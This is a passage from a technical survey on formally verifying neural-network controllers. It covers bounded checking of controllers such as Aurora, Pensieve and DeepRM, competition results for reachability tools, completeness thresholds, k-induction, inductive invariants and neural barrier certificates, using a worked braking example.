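Tools can also compute tighter bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use this verifier, which won the 2026 verification competition, to bound the next state of controller and environment together. Akinwande and colleagues go further with an algorithm called CLIPPER. By default, it encloses the possible states at each step in a box, which discards any connection between steps. If the boxes are too loose, it bounds later states with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances,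 which keeps those connections. It can also split a neuron into its two cases, or split the range of an intermediate state, and bound each part separately. On two benchmarks, with the same number of parts, splitting both starting and intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

### Why every extra step can be expensive

To prove that a query about even a single use of a ReLU network is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues translated a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to make all the clauses true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

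1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. "Not c" is 1 − c. The network adds up the results of all m clauses, and the sum equals m only if every clause is true. A full proof must also restrict the inputs to exactly 0 or 1, for example by requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½, which holds only at those two values when x is between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

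NP-completeness also requires that a violation be quick to confirm. Katz and colleagues argued that one can confirm it by running the network on the violating input. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identified a gap in this argument, because the input consists of real numbers and the argument set no limit on how long they might be when written out. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that such a limit exists. The 2021 paper also shows that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer.

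The formula's length grows linearly with the number of steps, but the search can become exponentially harder. The 2ⁿ possible combinations for a network of n neurons become 2ᵏⁿ for k copies. DeepRM, the job scheduler from the previous section, has only 20 neurons, so one copy has about a million combinations, but five copies have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks that are repeatedly applied to their own output. Deciding whether such a network can reach a given set of states in T steps is NP-complete if T counts towards the size of the problem, as it does when a checker writes out T copies of the network. The problem is NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. If the number of steps can be exponentially larger than the problem's description, the problem is in NEXP, a harder class. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

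These are worst cases, and often many of the combinations are impossible. In the braking example, six copies of one neuron allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. But the vehicle never moves away from the wall, so once the neuron becomes inactive, it stays inactive. Only seven combinations remain, one for each number of active steps from zero to six.

### A violation at the sixth step

We can now carry out the safety check for the braking example with D = 0.1. The vehicle is unsafe below 0.5 metres. From distance x, the closest it can get to the wall in one step is

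x − ½·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.1.

This value increases with x, so the closer the vehicle is to the wall now, the closer it can be after the next step. The worst run therefore starts at 1 metre and has the maximum drift at every step. The controller never moves the vehicle in this run, but it also cannot back the vehicle away from the wall, so the drift adds up. After n steps the vehicle is 1 − 0.1n metres from the wall.

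After five steps that distance is exactly 0.5 metres, which is still safe. The safety query is therefore UNSAT for every depth up to five steps. At six steps it is SAT, and the solver can return the run

1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4.

Someone who stopped at five steps could correctly report no violation within five steps, but would be wrong to call the controller safe. A longer series of UNSAT answers would not justify that conclusion either. If the drift is at most 0.01 metres per step, the first violation comes at step 51. If there is no drift, the vehicle never passes the 1-metre mark. The query returns UNSAT for both systems at every depth up to 50 steps, so telling them apart requires a deeper search or a proof that covers runs of every length.

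## What has bounded checking found in trained controllers, and at what cost?

Bounded checks have found faults in trained controllers for Internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling, often in runs of only one or two states. Showing that no violation exists usually takes more computation, and with exact methods the time can grow from seconds to hours when a few steps are added. In 2026, tools that enclose all reachable states proved requirements over 50 steps for several controllers and over 500 steps for one. The networks had at most about a thousand neurons.

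### Early experiments

*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), by Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, tried to verify a trained network for the cart-pole system, in which a cart moves left and right on a rail to balance a pole. The network reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and it sets the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds. Its neurons use an exponential function instead of ReLU, and the physics involves sines and cosines, so the researchers used iSAT3. This solver keeps an interval for each variable and narrows the intervals until it reaches a contradiction or a small box that may contain a solution.

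The first encoding turned the physics of a single step into more than 400 constraints. For the simpler of two properties, the solver needed 2 seconds for one step, 95 seconds for two steps and 660 seconds for three steps, which cover only 0.06 seconds of balancing. At four steps it exceeded the 15-minute limit.

Most of the variables in this encoding were intermediate results. Scheibler and colleagues therefore built the network and the physics into the solver as ready-made operations, which left it with five important values per step. The solver then checked the simpler property over 500 steps in 75 seconds. That check only involves finding which states can follow from a given range of starting states. The harder check is whether a run can reach a particular set of states, which also requires reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs, and the published results for it end at 10 steps. Rounding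 also widens the intervals a little at every operation, so the 500-step check needed 1,024 bits of precision. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that their method could handle only fairly short runs and very basic safety properties.

ReLU networks allow a different approach, because such a network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, computed these pieces exactly for controllers with two state variables. The braking controller has two pieces, which meet at x = 1. With D = 0.1, the vehicle is between 0.9 and 5 metres from the wall after one step. Splitting this range at 1 metre and applying each part's linear formula gives 0.8 to 3 metres after two steps. After six steps the range is 0.4 to 1.125 metres, which includes unsafe distances.

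Sotoudeh and Thakur's method starts each step from the result of the last one, while Reluplex, the solver they used for comparison, has to solve a new and longer query for every added step. Within an hour, Reluplex covered 6 steps of a quadcopter controller and 4 of a satellite controller, while their method covered 25 and 13. On a controller that should keep a pendulum upright, Reluplex covered 2 steps. Their method found a violation at step 51, after about 30 minutes, which a search limited to 50 steps would have missed. But much of the method's speed comes from having only two state variables, and most controllers have more.

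### An Internet traffic controller

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL, which passes its queries to the Marabou solver, to three published systems with small networks: Aurora (48 neurons), the video streamer Pensieve (384 neurons) and the job scheduler DeepRM (20 neurons). All the experiments ran on a single processor thread.

Aurora reads three statistics for each of its last ten sending rates, so it has 30 inputs. The statistics measure how the delay compares with the lowest delay so far, whether the delay is rising, and how many packets Aurora sent for each one that arrived. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and an output of 0 leaves it unchanged. The original network used the tanh function, which Marabou does not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network earned rewards similar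 to the original's, and their verdicts apply only to the retrained one.

They checked four properties. Conditions count as excellent if delays stay within 1% of the minimum and every packet arrives. Loss counts as high if Aurora sends at least two packets for each one that arrives, while delays stay close to the minimum. In the table, k is the number of states in the run.

| Property | Requirement | Kind | Result |
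|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In excellent conditions, Aurora eventually changes its rate | Liveness | No violation found for k up to 10 |
| 2 | In excellent conditions, Aurora eventually raises its rate | Liveness | Violated at k = 2 |
| 3 | When loss is high, Aurora lowers its rate at once | Safety | Violated at k = 1 |
| 4 | When loss stays high, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | Liveness | No violation found for k up to 8; no answer for k = 9 or 10 |

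In the violation of property 2, Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate on an excellent connection until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. This behavior can form a lasso because the sending rate is not one of the 30 inputs, so the recent history can repeat exactly while the rate continues to fall.

In the violation of property 3, Aurora leaves its rate unchanged despite heavy and fluctuating losses. The query allowed any history as a starting point, since a congestion controller should cope with sudden changes in the network. This history may therefore never occur on a real connection.

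Properties 3 and 4 describe the same situation, but a single wrong decision violates property 3, while only an endless series of them violates property 4. The results are compatible because Aurora sometimes fails to slow down immediately, but whiRL found no loop of up to eight states in which Aurora never slows down. A later version, whiRL 2.0, can prove some safety and liveness properties for runs of any length.

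The queries for properties 1 to 3 took seconds. Those for property 4 took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. From k = 9 they hit the 24-hour limit. The solver found no violation of property 1 or property 4, so it had to rule out every candidate for both. Property 4 probably took longer because it allows any loss above a threshold and any output that isn't negative, whereas property 1 fixes the packet statistics at exactly 1 and the output at exactly 0.

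Loops are easier to search for than the number of inputs suggests. Aurora's history has ten entries of three statistics each and shifts by one place at each step. In a loop of two states, the entries must therefore alternate between two sets of values, so there are 6 unknown numbers instead of 30.

### Video streaming and job scheduling

Pensieve streams video in four-second chunks. The first property is that it should not stream the whole video at the lowest resolution when every chunk arrives faster than it plays. The second is that it should not keep choosing higher resolutions when chunks arrive more slowly than they play and the buffer is almost empty. Eliyahu and colleagues checked both properties for every k from 2 to 8, or videos of 12 to 36 seconds. Each check took between a few seconds and about an hour.

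whiRL found a violation of the first property at every length. In each one, Pensieve downloaded every chunk after the first at the lowest resolution, although its inputs showed that the connection could carry more. It found no violation of the second property. Both are bounded-response requirements, so the UNSAT answers prove the second one for videos of these lengths. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible for the difference, because it heavily penalises interruptions in playback. A controller trained on such a reward has good reason to be too cautious.

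DeepRM assigns jobs to a cluster, which in these queries has 10 units of processing power and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps.

| Property | Situation | Required decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half the cluster is free, five small jobs are waiting | Start a job | Proved |
| 2 | The whole cluster is free, one large job is waiting | Start the job | Violated at k = 1 |
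| 3 | The cluster is full, five small jobs are waiting | Wait | Violated at k = 1 |
| 4 | The cluster is full, five large jobs are waiting | Wait | Violated at k = 1 |

The verdicts in the table follow the paper's numbering. According to the paper's text, whiRL also proved that DeepRM starts a single large job when the cluster is free, but the same paragraph lists property 2, which covers that situation, as violated. Each query took several seconds.

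Pensieve and DeepRM originally chose their actions at random, with learned probabilities. Because whiRL cannot handle random choices, Eliyahu and colleagues trained versions that always make the same decision in the same state. They also warn that some of the deployed systems include hand-written rules that overrule the network's obviously bad choices. A violation by the network alone therefore does not show that the complete system would fail. The thresholds, such as delays within 1% of the minimum, are somewhat arbitrary, and a different threshold might change a verdict.

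### A lunar lander

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues compared three exact methods on one controller, a recurrent network with two layers of 32 neurons. It steers a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad in unpredictable wind, and at each step it fires one of three engines or does nothing. Each method checked whether the spacecraft's tilt is sure to be below a given limit after t steps.

The oldest method, published by Akintunde and colleagues in 2019, unrolls the recurrent network into a feed-forward one. The second, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, writes the constraints for each step directly, and the newest adds bound propagation. The times below are in seconds, for a tilt limit of 6 degrees.

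| Steps | Unrolled network | Direct constraints | Direct constraints with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At ten steps, the newest method took 6.6 to 9.2 minutes, depending on the tilt limit. Hosseini and colleagues report that it is about an order of magnitude faster than the second method on the longer runs, but at ten steps their times differ by a factor of 3.5 to 4. The bounds help most in the first few steps, where they are tight enough to answer the query without any search. From the fourth step, the bounds are too loose for this, and the time jumps from 0.2 to 33 seconds.

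Even with better encodings, checking time still grows with the number of steps. When two or four agents had to move to a set of landmarks, it grew almost exponentially. For a pendulum controller with two recurrent layers of ten neurons, three of four searches to a depth of 20 steps timed out.

### How far tools reach in 2026

An annual competition compares tools for checking controllers in a closed loop with a physical system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. All four enclose the set of states the system can reach, including those between one control decision and the next. As with bound propagation, a loose enclosure can leave a requirement undecided.

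| Benchmark | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Quadrotor | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Unicycle model of a car | 50 | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | All four tools proved it, in at most 3.2 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | No tool settled it |
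| Airplane | 20 | Three tools found a violation |

The cart-pole controller must bring the pole upright and the cart to the middle of the rail within 8 seconds, then hold them there for 2 more. It acts every 20 milliseconds, as in the 2015 experiment, although the network and the requirement are different. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved this in under four minutes, but only after it had shrunk the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because the control steps are so frequent, and each one can loosen the enclosure further.

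The quadrotor has 12 state variables and a network of 192 neurons. CROWN-Reach, which extends the α,β-CROWN verifier to closed loops, had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts and check each separately. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each of the six uncertain starting values was 100 times narrower. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs appear safe, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to be useful. The difficulty is a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

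How a controller was trained can affect the time needed to check it as much as its size does. One benchmark has two networks of the same shape that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with an algorithm that adjusted the weights to whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to check the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

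The competition also shows that a solver is not always the best way to find a violation. CORA simulates random runs and computes an enclosure only for a run that breaks the requirement, to make sure that rounding errors did not cause the violation. JuliaReach starts from an extreme corner of the starting states, and it found a violation in the airplane benchmark within seven control steps. Another benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine networks of 100 neurons each. When the simulated pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved ten steps safe for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. They proved only one of the four cases when the pilot always chose the worst acceleration.

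The tools settled essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time for one double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14.

To check longer runs, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes the states reachable in the first part of a run and, separately, the states from which the system could become unsafe in the remaining steps. If the two sets do not overlap, and no earlier state is unsafe, the whole run is safe. In the braking example with D = 0.1, the vehicle is between 0.7 and 2 metres from the wall after three steps. It can become unsafe within two further steps only from a distance below 0.7 metres, so it is safe for five steps. Within three further steps, it can become unsafe from any distance below 0.8 metres. This overlaps with the first range, which is why the violation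 occurs at step six.

Akinwande and colleagues tested this on runs of 10, 20 and 50 steps, with networks of up to 1,000 neurons in one layer or 200 in each of three layers. For the largest network, which controls a car over 50 steps, a forward calculation took 2,928 seconds to check that the car reaches its goal and avoids an unsafe region. The combined method took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the unsafe region, so it was 3.7 times as fast overall. It was slower on the easiest benchmark, where the forward calculation took two or three seconds. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, it was faster for the unsafe region but slower for the goal.

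### Using a counterexample

Eliyahu and colleagues propose using a list of properties as an acceptance test that a controller must pass before training ends. They tried this on Aurora over seven training episodes. For the run lengths they could check, properties 1 and 4 already passed after the first episode. Properties 2 and 3 failed after every episode. Pensieve showed the same pattern over ten episodes. More training of the same kind did not fix the faults, which fits their suspicion that the reward punishes some failures heavily and others hardly at all.

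Developers can also add counterexamples to the training data, or write a rule that overrides the network in the situations the counterexamples reveal. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead change a few weights to correct the network's decision throughout a chosen region of inputs. One of their test cases was an aircraft network that sometimes advised a weak left turn that would steer the aircraft towards another aircraft.

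These remedies are harder to apply when the decision that caused the violation came many steps earlier. Retraining may also introduce new failures, because it can change the controller's behaviour in every state. Kresse and colleagues address both problems with a method called ReachECO, which works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the enclosure of reachable states touches the unsafe region, ReachECO searches for a different action at the last step. If none leads to safety, it goes back one step at a time until it finds an action that does. It then changes the action only in the affected cells and repeats the check from the earliest step that the change could affect. Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car.

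Sometimes no change to the controller can make a system safe. In the braking example, the controller already takes the safest action available when the drift carries the vehicle from 1 metre to 0.4. Searching back from there to the start would find no better action. To make this vehicle safe, its designers would have to let it reverse, reduce the drift or start it further from the wall.

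## When does a check of k steps prove safety for all time?

A check that finds no violation within k steps proves safety for all time only if something rules out a first violation at a later step. In a system with finitely many states, a large enough k is sufficient. Learned controllers usually have real-valued states, and for these no general method can determine how large k must be. The proof then needs something more, usually induction, which shows that good states cannot lead to a bad one, however long the system has run.

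### Completeness thresholds

A completeness threshold is a depth k such that a system with no violation within k steps has no violation at all. Suppose a system has N states and some run reaches a bad one. If we cut every loop out of that run, it visits each state at most once and so has at most N − 1 steps. So N − 1 is a threshold, but rarely a practical one, because a circuit with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

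Biere and colleagues described two sharper thresholds in their 1999 paper. One is the diameter, the smallest number of steps that is enough to get from any state to any other state it can reach. Every reachable bad state therefore lies within that many steps of the start. But confirming that the diameter is at most d requires showing that for every state reachable in d + 1 steps there is a route of at most d steps. An ordinary SAT solver cannot handle this combination of "for every" and "there is".

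The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. It is easier to test than the diameter, because a solver can look for a path of k steps in which all the states differ. If no such path exists, the shortest violation has fewer than k steps. But the recurrence diameter can be far larger than the diameter. If each of N states leads directly to all the others, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is N − 1.

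With real-valued states, both can be infinite. In the braking example without drift, a vehicle that starts at 9 metres passes through 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, approaching 1 metre forever without repeating a distance. No shorter route reaches any of these distances. With drift, a smaller D delays the first violation (to step 501 if D = 0.001, for example), so no single depth is enough for every value of D. A real computer stores only finitely many numbers, but this hardly helps, since one 64-bit number has about 10¹⁹ possible values.

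Every system trivially has a threshold, because the length of its shortest violation works as one, or 0 if it has no violation. But no method can compute the threshold in advance for learned controllers in general.

### What an algorithm can decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time. Hosseini and colleagues proved that requirements with a fixed time limit are decidable when the controller, the environment and the set of initial states are all piecewise linear, meaning that each can be described by finitely many linear pieces. ReLU, for example, has two. The constraints for t steps then form a finite list, and an exact mixed-integer solver always finishes on such a list. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, had proved a similar result for controllers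 without memory. The problem they studied is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable. Akintunde and colleagues sketch a proof that uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts.

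The proof builds a controller and environment that imitate a given machine. Their joint state consists of the machine's internal state, the symbol under the head, and two real numbers that encode the tape to the left and right of the head, with one digit per symbol. When the head moves right, the symbol just written becomes the first digit of the left-hand number, and the first digit of the right-hand number becomes the symbol under the head. Each step of the machine is one step of the system. The system has a single run, which reaches an accepting state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided "the system eventually accepts" would therefore decide whether the machine halts. Because there is only one run, the same argument applies to the safety property "the system never accepts".

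One step of this proof is delicate. The first digit of an ordinary decimal jumps from 4 to 5 as the number passes 0.5, but a ReLU network can compute only functions without jumps. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a later version of the proof goes wrong here, because it builds a step function out of ReLUs. The usual repair is to leave gaps between the codes. Suppose the tape's two symbols are the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. A number z that begins with 1 then lies between ¼ and ½, and one that begins with 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The formula

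ReLU(4z − 2) − ReLU(4z − 3)

gives 0 in the first range and 1 in the second, and its values in the gap don't matter. Hosseini and colleagues' own proof relies on older results that recurrent networks can imitate any Turing machine. Their environment only has to pass the network's output back to it as the next input.

The theorem rules out a method that settles every case, but some controllers can still be proved safe. An exact search that keeps raising k eventually finds any violation, but it runs forever if the system is safe, and any method of proof will fail on some safe systems.

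### k-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck introduced k-induction in 2000 as a way to prove hardware safe with a SAT solver. It consists of two queries, both of which must be UNSAT. With B(x) for "x is a bad state", as before, they are:

- Base case: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))
- Step case: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

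The base case is the ordinary bounded search from the initial states. The step case looks for k good states in a row followed by a bad one. It leaves out I, so the sequence can start in any state, including one that no run reaches.

If both queries are UNSAT, the system is safe forever. If it were not, some run would have a first bad state. The base case ensures that at least k states come before it, and these are all good because it is the first bad one. This contradicts the step case, which rules out a bad state immediately after k good states in a row.

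A small system shows why k may have to be larger than 1. It starts in state 0 and alternates between 0 and 1. It also has three states, 5, 6 and 7, that no run reaches. State 5 leads to 6, 6 leads to 7, and 7, the only bad state, leads back to itself.

| k | k good states followed by a bad one | Step case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, then 7 | SAT |
| 2 | 5, 6, then 7 | SAT |
| 3 | None, because no state leads to 5 | UNSAT |

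The base case for k = 3 covers the states 0, 1, 0, which are all good, so the system is safe. The SAT answers for k = 1 and k = 2 meant only that k was too small, not that the system had a fault.

Suppose state 5 also leads to itself. The sequence 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 has four good states before the bad one, and repeating 5 can make it as long as we like. The step case is then SAT for every k, although the system is still safe. We can fix this by requiring all the states in the step case to differ. This is sound because a shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice. The only candidate left is 5, 6, 7, so k = 3 is again enough. In a finite system, k-induction with this condition always eventually proves safety or finds a violation, because a path without repeats cannot go on forever.

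Excluding repeats may not help with real numbers. Suppose the braking vehicle has a sensor that misreads distances between 10 and 11 metres, and the requirement is that the vehicle never be in that range. Without drift this is clearly true, since the vehicle starts within 9 metres and never moves away from the wall. But the transition relation also permits the sequence

153, 77, 39, 20, 10.5,

which has four good distances followed by a bad one. The distance before x is 2x − 1, so we can extend the sequence backwards without limit, and no distance ever repeats. The step case is SAT for every k. If the model ruled out distances above 100 metres, it would be UNSAT at k = 4. Such limits on the state space often decide whether k-induction works.

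### A proof for a video streamer

Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL, the tool that had found violations in Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. The new version, whiRL 2.0, alternates between the two queries. If the bounded search finds a violation, the property is false. If the step case is UNSAT, the property is proved. If neither happens, the tool raises k by one and tries again until it runs out of time.

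The first version of whiRL checked only videos of up to 36 seconds, and found no case in which Pensieve, the video streamer, kept requesting higher resolutions on a poor connection. whiRL 2.0 proved a version of this property with k = 1, in about 20 minutes. Its queries allow any number of remaining chunks, so the result does not depend on the length of the video.

The proof also assumes that each four-second chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so the viewer watches at least as fast as the chunks arrive. The formal statement in the paper's appendix is narrower still. It requires all eight download times in Pensieve's recent history to be equal and allows only values spaced 0.1 seconds apart, which gives 111 cases. The proof therefore does not cover a connection whose speed varies from one chunk to the next. The network only has to rate some other resolution above the highest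 one, which is a weaker requirement than lowering the resolution. Within these limits, the guarantee holds at every step of a video of any length, which a bounded search could not have shown, however deep it went.

### Inductive invariants

When k = 1, the step case requires that no step lead from a good state to a bad one. If this holds and every initial state is good, the set of good states is itself an inductive invariant.

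This is enough for the braking example without drift. Suppose x ≥ 0.5. If x is at least 1, the next distance is ½x + ½, which is also at least 1. If x is below 1, the neuron is inactive and the vehicle does not move. In both cases the next distance is at least 0.5, and every initial distance is at least 1, so the vehicle is safe at all times. The query needs only one copy of the network.

With a drift of up to 0.01 metres per step, the same query is SAT, because a vehicle at 0.5 metres can drift to 0.49. The query therefore distinguishes two systems that a 50-step bounded search could not. The SAT result alone does not prove that the system with drift is unsafe, because the query does not require 0.5 metres to be reachable. In this case, a run can reach 0.5 metres after 50 steps.

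Often the set of good states is not inductive but a smaller set inside it is. For the vehicle with the faulty sensor, one such set is the states where x is between 1 and 9. It contains all the initial distances, a step from it leads to a distance between 1 and 5, and it excludes the distances from 10 to 11 that made k-induction fail.

Every safe system has such an invariant, namely the set of states that it can reach. This is the smallest one. The largest consists of all the states from which no run leads to a bad state. One can therefore search from either end:

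- Forward: start with the initial states and add their successors until a step adds nothing new.
- Backward: start with the good states and remove every state that has a step out of the set, until there is nothing left to remove.

For the faulty sensor, the forward search ends immediately, but the backward search never ends. The backward search removes the distances from 19 to 21, then those from 37 to 41, and so on.

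In other cases, the backward search ends and the forward search does not. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (Weiser, Esen and Rümmer, 2026) gives the example of a program that alternately adds 2 to a number x and subtracts 1 from it. The claim is that x never falls below its starting value x₀. A forward search finds new states forever, starting with x₀, x₀ + 2, x₀ + 1 and x₀ + 3. A backward search requires x to be at least x₀ + 1 before each subtraction. For that, x must be at least x₀ − 1 before each addition, which the claim already guarantees. The search therefore adds no further conditions and ends with the invariant that x is always at least x₀, and at least x₀ + 1 before a subtraction.

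Ordinary induction fails on this program because a good state with x = x₀ just before a subtraction leads to a bad one. Induction with k = 2 succeeds because the previous value of x would have to be x₀ − 2, which is already bad. Weiser and colleagues prove that a backward search that discards conditions already implied by others can prove everything that k-induction can. The search also applies to programs with recursive functions.

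Computing either set exactly may be impractical for a large network. An over-approximation is enough for a proof if it is also closed under steps and contains no bad state. Amir and colleagues note that finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general, so tools rely on templates, guesses and limited searches.

### Balancing a pole for ever

Hosseini and colleagues searched for invariants of three recurrent controllers for the cart-pole system. Starting with the cart at the centre and the pole upright, each controller had to keep the pole's tilt below a given limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre forever.

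Their algorithm runs the forward search alongside a second construction, which starts with every state in the model, reachable or not, and applies the transition relation repeatedly. If all the states that remain possible after t steps are good, and the first t steps from the initial states are also good, the system is safe for all time. Hosseini and colleagues call the resulting set a maximal invariant, but this construction is not the backward search. The construction resembles k-induction without the condition that the earlier states be good, which makes it weaker. In the small system above, it would fail at every depth because the bad state 7 always leads back to itself.

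The controller with two layers of 16 neurons passed for all four tilt limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in 5 to 12 seconds each. The controller with one layer of 16 neurons failed for all four, in under 3 seconds each. For the controller with one layer of 32 neurons, the algorithm proved the strictest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds, but it timed out after 10,000 seconds on both the 6 and 18 degree limits. Proving a strict limit also proves every looser one, so trying a stricter requirement can help when a proof attempt times out.

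The published description does not fully explain the successful proofs for the two-layer controller. Three of the four ended at depth 1 with a maximal invariant. The printed algorithm gives this result only if every state in the model meets the requirement, but the paper's state space includes cart positions up to 4.8, far outside the limit of 1. The experiment may have used a smaller state space, or the code may differ from the printed algorithm, and either would affect what the proofs cover. The proofs also apply to a simplified model of the physics that replaces sines and cosines with piecewise-linear functions.

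### Searching for the limits of a controller's behaviour

A safety property that fails can be weakened into one that holds. Aurora, the Internet traffic controller, sometimes lowers its sending rate on an excellent connection. To find out by how much, Amir and colleagues fixed the range of inputs that counts as excellent and asked the solver whether the output could fall to −b or below. If the answer was SAT, they tried a larger b, and if it was UNSAT, a smaller one. Each query halved the remaining interval, and within seconds the search found a decrease that Aurora never reaches in these conditions.

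In a second search, over the inputs, Amir and colleagues looked for the loss level above which Aurora always lowers its rate, up to a maximum that the user chooses. They ran this search on several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data, and found that the copies followed different rules. Some failed only when the highest ratio of packets sent to packets received in the recent history was at least twice the lowest. For others, only the absolute size of the ratios mattered. The copies would behave differently on connections unlike those in training, even though they had earned similar rewards.

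Amir and colleagues call the resulting bounds invariants. Each describes a single decision, but it holds for every state in the given range, and so at any step where a run is in that range. There is no need to show that the run stays in the range, because the bound doesn't cover states outside it.

They used the same idea to explain the failures of DeepRM, the job scheduler. They allowed any level of cluster use, rather than only full or empty, and filled the queue with five identical jobs. The solver proved within seconds that DeepRM always rates starting the second job above waiting. With such a queue, DeepRM therefore never ranks waiting first, even when the cluster is full. It makes this mistake in every full-cluster state with such a queue, although the counterexamples from the first version of whiRL had looked isolated.

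### Barrier certificates

An invariant over many real variables can have a complicated shape. A barrier certificate describes it with a function B that assigns a number to each state (unlike the B(x) above, which stood for "x is bad"). In its simplest form, B must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state;
- B(x′) ≤ B(x) for every step from x to x′.

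Along any run, B(x) then starts at or below 0 and never rises above it, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant.

For the braking example without drift, B(x) = ReLU(1 − x) is a barrier certificate. It is 0 at every initial distance and above 0.5 at every unsafe one. It never increases, because a vehicle at 1 metre or more stays at 1 metre or more, and a closer vehicle does not move. With any drift, a vehicle at 1 metre can move closer, so B rises above 0 and the third condition fails. A barrier certificate proves only that a run avoids the unsafe states. Proving that the run also reaches a target state requires a ranking function, and in a random environment a related kind of certificate bounds the probability of a violation.

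This B is a network with one neuron. For harder systems, researchers train a larger network as the certificate, then use a solver to check that the conditions hold for every state. The training itself doesn't need a guarantee, because a certificate that violates the conditions fails the check.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this check, which can be slow, for systems that change continuously instead of in steps. For these systems, the condition concerns the rate at which B changes, which depends on the network's slope. The method divides the state space into small regions, computes linear bounds on the network, its slope and the system's motion in each, and splits any region where the bounds are too loose. It checked two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, in 1.7 and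 5.8 seconds, while the exact solver dReal needed about 11 and 30 minutes. It checked a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time. The hardest benchmark needed about three million regions and 36 minutes.

When one of these systems has a control input that is not yet fixed, Vertovec and colleagues prove that at every point of the set some permitted input keeps the system inside it. A trained controller might choose a different input, so its choices need a separate check.

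### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

The condition that B never increase is strict, but it can be relaxed in the same way that k-induction relaxes induction. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets B rise by up to ε in a single step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than it was at the start. It also requires B to exceed (k − 1)·ε in every unsafe state. If B starts at or below 0, it is at or below 0 again after every k steps. In between, it can rise at most k − 1 times, by up to ε each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)·ε and the run cannot reach an unsafe state. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, if B starts at 0, it may reach 0.1 after one step but must be back at 0 or lower after two.

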